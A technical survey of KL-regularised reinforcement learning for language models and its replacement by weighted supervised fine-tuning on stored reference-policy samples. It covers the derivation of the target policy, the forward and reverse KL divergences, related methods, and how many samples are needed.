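# Replacing online KL-regularised reinforcement learning with training on precomputed samples

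## The training objective, the online loop and the offline substitute

KL-regularised reinforcement learning fine-tunes language models after their initial training. The model generates answers to a set of prompts, a reward function scores them, and an optimiser makes the high-scoring answers more likely, while a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. Developers use it to fit chat assistants to human preferences and to improve models at mathematics and programming. In the usual online form, the model keeps generating new answers throughout training. An offline alternative collects and scores a single set of answers before training begins, gives each one a weight, and then runs ordinary supervised training on the stored set.

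### The objective

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions. A language model is a policy because, for any prompt x, it assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). The probability π(y|x) of a whole answer y is the product of its tokens' probabilities. A rollout is a complete answer sampled from the model, or a whole multi-turn exchange.

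The reward r(x, y) is a single number for each answer. When quality is a matter of taste, developers usually train a second network, the reward model, on human comparisons between answers. They don't need a reward model if a program can check the result, for example by matching the final answer to a maths problem or running a unit test. The outcome of the check is then used as the reward, called a verifiable reward.

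The remaining ingredient is the reference policy πref, a fixed model that is usually the checkpoint from which training starts. With πθ for the model in training, the objective is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(πθ || πref)

where the first term is the average reward of answers sampled from πθ. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it is the average, again over answers sampled from πθ, of log(πθ(y|x)/πref(y|x)), so the model pays for answers that it has come to favour much more than the reference policy does. The coefficient β sets the price.

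Without the KL penalty, the model would collapse onto a few answers. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that if one answer has the highest reward, the policy that maximises expected reward puts all its probability on that answer. This would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026) illustrate the trade-off with a small example in *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards). A prompt has two possible answers, one right (reward 1) and one wrong (reward 0), and the reference policy gives each half the time. The untrained model scores 0.5. With β = 1, a model that always gives the right answer earns a reward of 1 minus a penalty of log 2, about 0.69, so it scores 0.31, less than the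 untrained model. The best policy gives the right answer about 73% of the time. With β = 0.1, the penalty for always giving the right answer is only 0.07, and the best policy is right almost always.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI applied this objective to a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), well before the current interest in reasoning. They took the idea of the KL constraint from earlier work by Jaques and colleagues. They asked people to pick the best of four continuations of a text, trained a reward model on the choices, and then maximised r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/ρ(y|x)), where ρ is the original model. Its expected value is the objective above. People preferred the stylistic continuations of a model fine-tuned with 5,000 comparisons to those of the original model 86% of the time. The labellers judged only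 style, and the researchers relied on the KL term to keep the text coherent and on topic.

Ziegler and colleagues call a run "offline" when people label only samples from the original model, before the policy starts to train. The policy still generates new text throughout the run, so its training would now be called online.

### One step of the online loop

The average reward in the objective is taken over answers sampled from πθ, which changes with every update. Text is also discrete, so an optimiser cannot backpropagate through sampling. Policy-gradient methods estimate the gradient instead. The oldest of them, REINFORCE, samples answers from the model and multiplies the gradient of each answer's log-probability by its reward. This gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of expected reward only if the samples come from the current model (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Fine-Tuning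 on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data*).

Two descendants of REINFORCE dominate language-model training. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski et al., 2017) introduced PPO for simulated robots and Atari games. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) for mathematical reasoning. A step of either algorithm runs roughly as follows.

The trainer generates answers to a batch of prompts using πold, a frozen copy of the current model. GRPO needs several answers per prompt; *DeepSeekMath* used 64. The reward function then scores every answer.

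Next the trainer turns rewards into advantages, which measure how much better an answer did than expected. PPO gets the expected reward from a critic, a separate network that learns to predict reward and is typically about as large as the policy. GRPO drops the critic and instead subtracts the mean reward of a group of answers to the same prompt, then divides by the group's standard deviation. If one answer in a group of four is right, it gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one gets about −0.58. If all four are right, or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group, although generating it took as much compute as any other. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), practitioners often use far more samples per prompt with GRPO than with PPO because GRPO's advantages depend on the other answers in the group.

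The update raises the probability of tokens with positive advantages and lowers that of tokens with negative ones. To reuse a batch for several updates, PPO and GRPO multiply each advantage by the token's ratio πθ/πold and clip that ratio, typically to between 0.8 and 1.2. Once a token with a positive advantage has become 20% more likely than it was at the start of the step, raising its probability further does not increase the objective. Schulman and colleagues tested clipping at this setting on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 with no clipping or penalty, though a very poor result on one task pulled the second average down.

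Clipping discourages moves away from πold, a copy of the model only one step old, while the KL penalty in the objective penalises divergence from πref, the model from the start of training. PPO for language models usually subtracts the penalty from the reward at each token, as in OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). GRPO adds the penalty directly to the loss, with a coefficient of 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*.

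Finally, the trainer discards the answers, copies the new weights to the engine that generates text, and starts the next step. Generation often takes up most of a step's time.

### The offline procedure and its relatives

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest way to train on a fixed dataset. It takes prompts with ready-made answers and raises the log-probability of each answer, token by token. It uses no reward and no explicit penalty for moving away from the starting model, and it weights every answer equally.

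Weighted SFT is supervised fine-tuning with each answer's loss multiplied by a weight. Shu and colleagues use it to replace the online loop in a procedure they call BOLT. For every prompt, they sample N answers from the reference policy and give each one a reward r. An answer's weight is exp(r/β) divided by the average of exp(r/β) over that prompt's N answers. This formula follows from the known optimum of the KL-regularised objective. They store the prompts, answers and weights, then train on them for several epochs. Training requires no further generation or scoring, and the reference model doesn't have to be in memory.

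In a group of four answers with one right, as before, the right answer gets a weight of 1.90 and each wrong one 0.70 at β = 1. At β = 0.1, the weights are close to 4 and 0. GRPO would directly lower the probability of the wrong answers. The weights here are never negative, so a wrong answer loses probability only because the right one takes up more of it.

*DRIFT* (Mu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the same plan to conversations in which a model that answers wrongly receives a fixed message such as "Incorrect, please try again" and makes another attempt. It samples whole exchanges from the reference policy and weights each by a return that is higher the sooner the model succeeds. It trains only on the last turn, with the earlier turns as context, because a high weight on the whole exchange would also reward the failed attempts. The implementation therefore only approximates the full-exchange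 objective.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, starts from the same objective and also trains on stored data, but the data are pairs. For each prompt there is an answer yw that people preferred and an answer yl that they rejected. The loss is

−log σ( β log[πθ(yw|x)/πref(yw|x)] − β log[πθ(yl|x)/πref(yl|x)] )

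where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training widens the gap between the two log-ratios, with no separate reward model. In the standard recipe both answers come from the reference policy. Rafailov and colleagues also allow for public datasets whose source model is unavailable, in which case they first fit a reference policy to the preferred answers.

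### From fixed data to strict on-policy sampling

The difference between online and offline training is one of degree. Training is on-policy when the samples come from the current version of the model, and off-policy when they come from an earlier version or another source.

| Data regime | Source of the answers | When new answers arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed human dataset | People | Never |
| One batch from the reference policy | The model before training | Never |
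| Periodic renewal | The model as it was at the last renewal | After a set number of updates |
| Asynchronous training | Recent versions of the model, sometimes several within one answer | Continuously, while training runs |
| Strict on-policy sampling | The current model | Before every update |

For data that the model generates itself, Wang and colleagues describe much of this range with one number, S, the number of gradient steps between renewals of the sampling model. S = 1 is strict on-policy REINFORCE. If S equals the number of steps in the whole run, the model trains on a single batch generated by the initial model. STaR, RAFT, ReST and the rejection-sampling stage of Llama 2, which fine-tune a model on its own better answers, all renew the sampling model rarely. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) reports runs with four rounds of generation, each followed by 1,024 updates. A human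 dataset does not fit on this scale because no version of the model wrote it, and training on it with the simple weight exp(r/β) no longer has the optimum of the original objective as its target.

Exact on-policy training is rare in practice, partly because training runs reuse samples. Ziegler and colleagues made four passes over each batch, so after the first pass the model was learning from text generated by a slightly earlier version of itself. *DeepSeekMath* avoided this by making a single update per round of sampling.

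Another cause is the wish to keep hardware busy. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes most large-scale implementations as still synchronous, with generation and training taking turns. Asynchronous systems run both at once but introduce some policy lag, which is the number of updates between the model that produced a sample and the model now learning from it. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) defines the lag separately for each token, because new weights can reach the generating engine while an answer is half written. The system behind *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) deliberately updates the weights mid-answer to keep the data as fresh as possible without pausing generation. In *Avalon-M1* (2026), training and generation share one set of weights, which removes the delay of copying them, but a group of answers begun at step N may still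 finish at step N + k.

Even with no lag and identical weights, the software that generates text and the software that trains the model can assign different probabilities to the same token, because they order floating-point arithmetic differently. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) isolates this effect by building a generation engine that matches the trainer bit for bit. A REINFORCE run on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with the ordinary engine reached a training reward of 0.574, then fell to 0.255 after step 280. With the matched engine, the run stayed stable and reached 0.753.

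In *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, however, Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026) trained successfully on samples that lagged by up to 400 updates, using a squared-error loss in place of the policy gradient. Their penalty pulls the model towards the policy that generated the samples rather than a fixed reference, so the objective is not quite the same. Still, the two results suggest that how much stale data a run can tolerate depends heavily on the loss.

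### What the objective requires

The objective contains a reward, a reference policy and a value of β, and changing any of them changes which policy is best. *DeepSeekMath* changes the reference policy in its iterative variant, resetting it to the current model at the start of each iteration. The objective does not contain the critic, the group average, the ratio to πold or the clip. They make a noisy gradient estimate usable, and a different optimisation method can drop them without changing the objective. Korbak and colleagues make this distinction in general terms, between defining the distribution a model should have and approximating it.

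It is less clear whether fresh sampling is part of the objective or only a way to estimate it. Shu and colleagues take the second view, writing that online rollouts "estimate the objective; they are not the target policy". Mu and colleagues explain why precomputed samples can replace online ones. The online gradient is an average over the current model's answers, so estimating it requires new answers after each update. If training instead measures the distance to the optimal policy with the two arguments of the KL divergence swapped, the average is over the optimal policy's answers. That distribution does not change during training, so weighted samples from the reference policy can stand in for it. The swap does not change which model is best if the network can represent the optimal policy exactly.

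A stored batch, however, contains only answers sampled from the reference policy, and reweighting them cannot add a missing answer. Online training samples from the current policy as it changes, so it may produce answers that the reference policy almost never gives. How often this matters is largely an empirical question.

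## From the reward objective to weighted supervised training

A short derivation connects the online objective to weighted SFT. Every step is exact except one, which swaps the two arguments of a KL divergence. This swap can change which model is best when the network can't represent the ideal policy.

### The target policy

Take a single prompt and drop x from the notation. As a sum over all possible answers y, the objective is

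J(π) = Σ π(y) [ r(y) − β log( π(y) / πref(y) ) ]

The reward r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), so it can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / [ πref(y) exp(r(y)/β) ] )

This is almost a KL divergence, except that the quantity in square brackets doesn't sum to 1 over all answers. Its sum is

Z = Σ πref(y) exp(r(y)/β)

which is also the average of exp(r/β) over answers sampled from the reference policy. Dividing by Z gives a proper distribution, the target policy:

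π*(y) = πref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The division leaves a constant behind, and the objective becomes

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π || π*)

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. So π* is the unique best policy. It scores β log Z, and any other policy scores lower by β times its reverse KL to π*. Mu and colleagues reach the same result with Lagrange multipliers, as does *Scaling Online RLVR Done Right with Decoupled Generation & Optimization*, a 2026 ICLR Blogposts article that introduces a weighted-SFT method called DGO. The formula holds only if Z is finite, which any bounded reward guarantees. With many prompts, each has its own Z and target, and the identity holds for the average over prompts.

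We can check this on the earlier prompt with two answers, which the reference policy gets right half the time. At β = 1, Z is (e + 1)/2, or about 1.86, so the best possible score is log Z, or about 0.62. The untrained model scored 0.50 and a model that is always right scored 0.31. Their reverse KLs to π* are 0.12 and 0.31, which equal the gaps between their scores and the best possible score.

Only differences in reward affect π*, because a constant added to every reward cancels in the division by Z. Two answers with the same reward keep the relative odds they had under πref, so with a pass/fail check, π* raises the probability of a careful derivation and a lucky guess by the same factor. An answer with zero probability under πref stays at zero whatever its reward. For any target distribution that also gives such answers zero probability, a reward can be chosen that makes the target π*. *A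 Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) does this by setting the reward to β times the log-ratio of the target to πref.

The exponential in π* depends on the direction of the KL penalty towards πref. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) compares the usual penalty, KL(πθ||πref), with KL(πref||πθ). The second gives a different optimum, β πref(y) / (λ − r(y)), where λ makes the probabilities sum to 1. On the two-answer prompt at β = 0.1, that policy is right 95% of the time, while π* is right 99.995% of the time. Weighted SFT keeps the usual penalty, and therefore the same π*, but reverses the divergence between πθ and π*.

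### From reverse to forward KL

By the identity, maximising the online objective means minimising the reverse KL, KL(πθ||π*). Estimating it directly takes fresh samples because each update makes the stored answers off-policy, as Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues point out in *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (2025).

Weighted SFT minimises the forward KL instead:

KL(π*||πθ) = Σ π*(y) log π*(y) − Σ π*(y) log πθ(y)

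The first sum doesn't depend on the model's parameters, so only the second matters for training. It is the ordinary supervised loss on answers drawn from π*. Nobody has a cheap way to draw such answers, but π* is just the reference policy times a known factor, and substituting the formula gives

−Σ π*(y) log πθ(y) = −E[ w(y) log πθ(y) ], with y sampled from πref and w(y) = exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The weights average 1 over the reference policy's answers.

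| Step | Status | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| π* = πref exp(r/β)/Z is the best policy | Exact | Z is finite |
| J = β log Z − β KL(πθ\|\|π*) | Exact for every πθ | None beyond the first |
| Replace KL(πθ\|\|π*) by KL(π*\|\|πθ) | Substitution | Same optimum if the network can represent π* |
| Rewrite the average over π* as a weighted average over πref | Exact | Samples come from πref itself |
| Use a finite batch and an estimated Z | Approximation | Error depends on the number of samples |

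The condition in the fourth row is easy to break by accident. If the trainer generates answers at a lower temperature, or with a cut-off that removes unlikely tokens, the samples no longer come from πref and the weight needs a further correction.

Published descriptions of the third row differ. According to the ICLR Blogposts article, online training can be "reformulated exactly as offline supervised fine-tuning". Mu and colleagues also call the two "equivalent", but claim exact equivalence only for networks that can represent π* and give an approximate argument for other networks. In 2022, by contrast, Korbak and colleagues wrote that generative distributional control, an earlier fine-tuning method that minimises a forward KL, is not equivalent to reinforcement learning because it averages over the target distribution rather than the model. Theirs is the accurate description of the two objectives.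 The article's "exactly" is correct for the rewriting under πref, but not for the earlier change in the direction of the KL.

### When the two directions choose different models

Both divergences are zero at π* and positive everywhere else, so they share an optimum when the network can represent π*. When it can't, the nearest policy it can represent depends on which divergence is minimised.

Korbak and colleagues warn that the target π* may lie outside the set of distributions a language model can represent. Under π*, the probability of the next token is its reference probability multiplied by V(after)/V(before), where V is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's completions from that point. With a pass/fail reward and a small β, V is roughly proportional to the chance of finishing correctly, so to match π*, the network's probabilities would have to reflect how much each token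 changes that chance. Suppose the reference policy guesses the last digit of a long calculation and is right one time in ten. At β = 0.1, π* is right more than 99.9% of the time, because the weights come from a checker that has the answer. The network can match this only if it learns to do the calculation or memorises the result.

A small example shows what can go wrong. A prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, and the reference policy gives each a probability of one third. A and C are correct (reward 1) and B is wrong (reward 0). With β at about 0.31, the target probabilities for A, B and C are (0.49, 0.02, 0.49). Suppose the network can represent only two policies, the uniform U and the lopsided S.

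| Policy | A | B | C | Forward KL(π*\|\|π) | Reverse KL(π\|\|π*) | Objective J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π* | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0 | 0 | 0.88 |
| U | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| S | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.73 |

U has the lower forward KL and S has the lower reverse KL. Most of S's forward KL comes from C, a good answer that the target gives 49% of the time and S only 5%. Most of U's reverse KL comes from B, which U gives a third of the time and the target almost never. Supervised training with perfect weights and unlimited samples would therefore produce U, even though S scores higher on the objective. U is wrong a third of the time and S only 5%. Because U is also the reference policy, the training would leave the policy unchanged.

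The example shows that the two KL directions can favour different policies, but not how often they do, because no real network is limited to two policies. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) gives a more natural example. An agent chooses a number, and −1 and +1 earn a high reward while 0 earns a low one. If the policy can have only one peak, the supervised fit centres it on 0, the worst choice, because 0 is the average of the two good actions. Minimising reverse KL would put the peak on one of the good actions.

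Forward KL tends to give a more cautious, spread-out policy than reverse KL, but not always. The ICLR Blogposts article calls forward KL "mode-covering" and reverse KL "mode-seeking", and forward KL does become infinite if the model gives zero probability to an answer that the target allows. *Symmetric Behavior Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025), which uses the names "forward" and "reverse" the other way round, has an example that fits these labels less well. The target is (0.05, 0.70, 0.25) and the available policies are (0.75, 0.15, 0.10) and (0.20, 0.05, 0.75). Forward KL is lower for the first policy (1.17 against 1.50), although that policy puts three quarters of its probability on the target's least likely action. Reverse KL is lower for the second (0.97 against 1.71). Neither policy fits the target well, and the two divergences rank them differently because they penalise different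 errors.

### Policies close to the target

The network may come close to π* even if it can't reproduce it exactly, and two papers argue that the choice of direction then hardly matters. Both measure closeness by the total variation distance Δ, half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities in two distributions. Δ ranges from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they have no answer in common.

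The ICLR Blogposts article states that the gap between the two KLs is at most of order Δ². Its proof starts by equating KL(P||Q) − KL(Q||P) with Σ (P(y) − Q(y)) log(P(y)/Q(y)), but that expression is the sum of the two KLs. For π* and U in the three-answer example, the sum is 1.00 and the difference is 0.36. The final bound still holds, because two non-negative numbers can't differ by more than their sum.

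A bound of order Δ² on the gap between the two KL divergences is too weak to show that they become interchangeable as the model approaches π*. Each divergence is also of order Δ² near π*, and never less than 2Δ², so one could stay at double the other however close the model came. To show that they become interchangeable, the bound on the gap has to shrink faster than the divergences.

Mu and colleagues prove this stronger result. They write the model's error on each answer as a fraction of the target, u(y) = (πθ(y) − π*(y))/π*(y), and expand both divergences in u. The first-order terms vanish because the errors πθ(y) − π*(y) sum to zero. Both expansions begin with the same term, ½ Σ π*(y) u(y)², and differ only from the third order on. So the gap between the divergences is at most a constant times Δ³, and their ratio tends to 1. The proof is sound if the set of answers is finite, the model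 and the target give nonzero probability to the same answers, and no |u(y)| is close to 1.

The last assumption is the hardest to satisfy. The method suggested in the proof is to keep Δ below m/2, where m is the probability of the target's least likely answer, and the constant in the bound grows as 1/m². A 500-token answer whose tokens each have probability 0.9 has a probability of about 10⁻²³, and the least likely answers are far rarer than that. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the KLs may well agree at larger Δ. But for full-length text, the theorem guarantees agreement only when Δ is extremely small.

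A small β shrinks it further, because wrong answers become very rare under π*. A small β also moves π* away from the starting model. The ICLR Blogposts article argues that the penalty keeps π* near πref by design, so Δ stays small throughout training. This is reasonable for a large β. The table gives the values for the two-answer prompt, with the model still at its starting point.

| β | How often π* is right | Δ from the start to π* | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Half the smallest target probability |
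|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| 0.3 | 97% | 0.47 | 0.54 | 1.01 | 0.017 |
| 0.1 | 99.995% | 0.50 | 0.69 | 4.31 | 0.00002 |

At β = 1 the two KLs nearly agree. At β = 0.1, the value used in both papers' experiments, the reverse KL is six times the forward KL. If the reference policy were right only 1% of the time, the starting distance at β = 0.1 would be 0.99, close to the maximum. Shu and colleagues note more generally that training may start outside the local region when β is low or rewards range widely. They therefore include the quality of the forward fit as an explicit error term in their main result and don't assume that the two projections agree.

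The policy can start far from π*, because the comparison between the two KLs matters where training ends. But a distant start means that the penalty alone doesn't guarantee closeness, so the network has to fit π* well first. Even then, the two KLs must be compared at both F, the policy with the lowest forward KL, and R, the policy with the lowest reverse KL. Suppose they differ by at most ε at each policy. F's reverse KL is then at most ε above its forward KL. F's forward KL is no higher than R's, which is at most ε above R's reverse KL. F's reverse KL therefore exceeds R's by at most 2ε, so choosing F over R lowers the objective by at most 2βε. The argument requires both policies to be near the target, a condition that Shu and colleagues also state. In the three-answer example, Δ is 0.31 for U and 0.44 for S, while the rarest answer has a target probability of 0.02.

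A model with a low forward KL can still put too much probability on an answer that the target almost never gives. On the two-answer prompt at β = 0.1, a model that is wrong 1% of the time has a forward KL of 0.010 and a reverse KL of 0.044. The objective multiplies the reverse KL by β, however, so the model falls only 0.004 short of the optimum. A small β makes the two divergences differ more, but it also reduces how much each unit of difference lowers the objective. Only experiments can show how much reward a real language model loses when it is trained on the forward KL instead of the reverse, because these bounds don't determine it.

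### Where the derivation came from

Dayan and Hinton proposed in 1997 to treat rewards as probabilities, so that reinforcement learning could use expectation-maximisation, which alternates between weighting data and fitting a model to it. Peters and Schaal (2007), in *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*, turned this into an algorithm for robot arms. They transform the rewards to make them all positive, then use Jensen's inequality to bound the logarithm of the transformed reward from below by a weighted log-likelihood. Each round collects actions from the current policy, gives each a weight that rises exponentially with its reward, and fits the next policy by weighted regression. A simulated arm with three joints learned motor commands almost identical to the analytic optimum in about two hours of real-time training. An arm with seven joints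 took about six hours and matched its optimum less closely.

*Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (2021) notes that this first version covered only tasks with immediate rewards. It also had no fixed reference policy, so repeating it lowers the effective β. One exact round with weight exp(r/β) turns πref into π*. A second round, on samples from π*, gives a policy proportional to πref exp(2r/β), which is equivalent to halving β. After k rounds β has been divided by k, and as k grows the policy concentrates on the highest-reward answers alone. *Improving Policy Gradient by Exploring Under-appreciated Rewards* (2016) notes that the optimum of reward-weighted regression puts all its probability on a best sequence, whereas the optimum of RAML spreads probability in proportion to exponentiated reward. Weighted SFT on one stored batch keeps the original β because it stops after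 the first round.

*Reward Augmented Maximum Likelihood for Neural Structured Prediction* (RAML; Norouzi, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) brought the change of KL direction to text and speech. It observed that maximising regularised expected reward and minimising RAML's supervised loss both minimise a KL divergence to the same optimal distribution, but in opposite directions. That distribution is proportional to exp(r/τ), where τ plays the role of β and there is no reference policy. The reward was the negative edit distance to a known correct output, so the target could be sampled almost directly by choosing a number of edits and applying them at random. Training needed neither importance weights nor samples from the model, and it started from random initial weights.

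On TIMIT, a speech benchmark, RAML at τ = 0.9 reduced the phone error rate from 22.2% with ordinary maximum likelihood to 19.9%, although nearly all its training targets contained deliberate errors. On English-to-French translation, RAML raised the average BLEU score (a measure of overlap with human translations) from 36.5 to 36.9. Both results show that reward information improves on ordinary supervised training, but neither tests whether the forward fit is as good as reinforcement learning.

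Norouzi and colleagues also derived an exact expression for the reverse KL minus the forward KL, valid at any distance from the target. It is a quarter of the difference between two variances of log(πθ/π*), the first under a blend of the two distributions closer to the model and the second under a blend closer to the target. This explains why the reverse KL is larger for U in the three-answer example. The log-ratio is extreme only at the bad answer B, which is common under U and rare under π*, so the first variance is larger. They suggested adding the variance terms to the loss as a correction but did not try it.

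*Advantage-Weighted Regression* (Peng, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) presents the version with a KL constraint towards the sampling policy, and credits earlier work for most of the derivation. It maximises the improvement over μ, the policy that collected the data, subject to a limit on KL(π||μ), and β is the Lagrange multiplier of that limit. It then projects the optimum onto the network with the forward KL, as weighted SFT does. In this paper, μ is a mixture of past policies held in a replay buffer and changes during training.

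Peng and colleagues use the weights exp((R − V)/β), where R is the return and V its average in the current state. Within a single state, V cancels when the weights are divided by Z. But their final loss leaves out that division, so V affects how much each state counts. The same choice would have a large effect in language models trained with pass/fail rewards at β = 0.1. Suppose the reference policy solves one prompt 90% of the time and another 1% of the time. With the bare weight exp(r/β), the easy prompt gets about 90 times the total weight of the hard one. If each prompt's average reward is subtracted first, the hard prompt gets about 80 times as much as the easy one. Peng and colleagues cap very large weights, which would limit such swings, and they found the baseline V crucial on their simulated control tasks. Dividing by each prompt's own Z gives every prompt the same average weight.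 The balance between prompts would not affect the optimum if the network could represent π* on all of them, but it matters when prompts compete for capacity.

Language-model researchers now often cite Korbak and colleagues' interpretation, in which πref is a Bayesian prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence from the reward, and π* is the posterior, the prior updated by the evidence. Maximising the KL-regularised objective is then variational inference, which means approximating the posterior with the closest distribution that the model can represent, as measured by reverse KL. With a pass/fail reward and β close to zero, the posterior is the reference policy conditioned on giving a correct answer.

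Recent methods apply the older derivation to large language models. Du, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF in an SFT Way*, use it to align models with human preferences, while DGO and the DRIFT method of Mu and colleagues use it with verifiable rewards and train on answers sampled from the reference policy. The ICLR Blogposts article acknowledges RAML and advantage-weighted regression as forerunners. Stored answers can also be used without changing the KL direction. Bartoldson and colleagues target the same π* by minimising the squared error between the model's and the target's log-probabilities, a loss that works with samples from any distribution that gives every answer a nonzero probability.

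## How many precomputed samples are enough

The training target of weighted SFT is π* only if the loss is averaged over all the answers the reference policy could give. In practice, the average is over N stored answers per prompt (16 in DRIFT), and the weights use an estimate of Z computed from the same N answers. The N required depends on how rarely the reference policy produces the answers that π* makes likely.

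### Coverage and effective sample size

Coverage is how much probability the sampling distribution gives to the answers that the target favours. For a single answer, it is measured by the density ratio π*(y)/πref(y), which equals the weight w(y). If the ratio is 100, the target gives the answer 100 times as often as the reference policy does, so each stored copy has to count as 100 copies. Theorists call the largest ratio over all answers the concentrability, C, and a small C means good coverage. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, Z is at least 1, so C can't exceed exp(1/β), which is 2.7 at β = 1 and 22,026 at β = 0.1.

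Importance sampling means estimating an average under one distribution from weighted samples of another. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, showed that it takes about exp(KL(π*||πref)) samples. Write L for this KL divergence, which is also the average of log w over the target's answers. With exp(L + t) samples, the expected error in the average of a function f is at most

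‖f‖ ( e^(−t/4) + 2 √P(log w > L + t/2) )

where ‖f‖ is the root-mean-square size of f and P is a probability, both under the target. With only exp(L − t) samples, the average weight, which should be 1, usually comes out well below 1. These upper and lower limits meet only if log w is close to L for most of the target's answers. Chatterjee and Diaconis find this fairly common in large systems, but it can fail badly with pass/fail rewards. They prove much the same result for weights divided by their own sum, which is the version that BOLT and DRIFT use.

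The effective sample size describes a particular set of weights:

N_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

The effective sample size, N_eff, equals N if all the weights are equal and 1 if a single sample has all the weight. According to *Stable Asynchrony* (2026), the noise in a weighted gradient shrinks as if the batch held N_eff samples instead of N. For a large batch, N_eff is close to N divided by the average of w² under the reference policy. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that N_eff is therefore at most N/exp(L), so it falls exponentially as the target moves away from the reference.

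*Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (Sanz-Alonso, 2016) gives a simple reason for the exponential. The KL divergence between a set of weights on N samples and uniform weights is at most log N, which occurs when one sample holds all the weight. If KL(π*||πref) is larger than log N, no weighting of those samples can reproduce the difference between the two distributions.

A variance calculation can also give a sample size, sometimes a much larger one. Suppose an answer has 20 independent two-way choices, and the reference policy gets each one right 50% of the time and the target 90%. The KL rule gives about 1,600 samples and the variance rule about 20,000. In other problems the two rules agree. Li, Reimann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond exponential tilting*, applied both to simulating rare events and found that the required sample size grew at the same rate under each.

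### A problem that the reference policy solves 1% of the time

Take a pass/fail reward with β = 0.1, and a prompt that the reference policy answers correctly 1% of the time. Since exp(1/β) is 22,026, Z is 0.01 × 22,026 + 0.99, or about 221. The target is right 99.6% of the time. A right answer has a weight of 99.6 and a wrong one 0.0045. The KL divergence from the reference to the target is

0.9955 × log 99.6 + 0.0045 × log 0.0045 ≈ 4.56

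and exp(4.56) is about 95, so the rule asks for about 95 samples.

The threshold of 95 samples still leaves a 38% chance that none of the answers is right, and reducing that chance to 5% takes about 300 samples. The estimate of Z is even noisier, with a standard error about as large as Z itself at 95 samples. Reducing that error to 10% of Z takes about 9,800 samples.

With eight samples, 92% of such prompts have no successful answer. Every answer then has reward 0, so the estimate of Z is exp(0) = 1 and all eight weights are 1. Under GRPO the model would learn nothing from this group, but weighted SFT trains it on all eight failures as if they were demonstrations. This has little average effect at the start of training, because the failures are typical of the model's own answers. Later it keeps the model close to the reference policy on that prompt, and over several epochs the model can memorise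 those particular failures.

If one of the eight answers is right, the estimate of Z is (22,026 + 7)/8, or about 2,754, and the right answer gets a weight of 8 where the true weight is 99.6. No single weight can exceed N, because the N weights always add up to N. Across many prompts of this difficulty, right answers get about 8% of the total weight, while exact weights would give them 99.6%. The error always biases training towards leaving the model as it was. With 64 samples per prompt, right answers' share rises to 47%, and with 300 it rises to 95%.

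The second theorem of Chatterjee and Diaconis predicts this failure. Low-weight answers, which here are the wrong ones, hold 0.4% of the target's probability, but with too few samples the weighted estimate of that share is usually exactly 100%. For eight samples, the theorem implies at least a 71% chance of this, and the actual chance is 92%.

The effective sample size, N_eff, measures how unequal the observed weights are and takes no account of answers that the sample missed. A group of eight failures has equal weights and therefore the maximum N_eff of 8, while a group with one success is more useful but has an N_eff of almost exactly 1. A trainer who monitors N_eff should therefore also count the groups with no success.

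The next table repeats the calculation for other success rates, all at β = 0.1.

| Reference success rate | Target success rate | True weight of a right answer | exp(KL) | Samples for a 95% chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99.995% | 2.0 | 2 | 5 |
| 1 in 10 | 99.96% | 10 | 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 99.6% | 99.6 | 95 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 96% | 957 | 620 | about 3,000 |
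| 1 in 10,000 | 69% | 6,878 | 303 | about 30,000 |
| 1 in a million | 2% | 21,552 | 1.2 | about 3 million |

When the reference policy's success rate is at least 1 in 100, exp(KL) is close to the average number of attempts it needs for one success. At 1 in 10,000, the rule fails because it gives 303 samples, and there is a 97% chance that none of them is right. The target gives 69% of its probability to right answers, with log w = 8.8, and 31% to wrong ones, with log w = −1.2. The average log w is 5.7, which is far from both values, so the condition that log w stays near L is not met.

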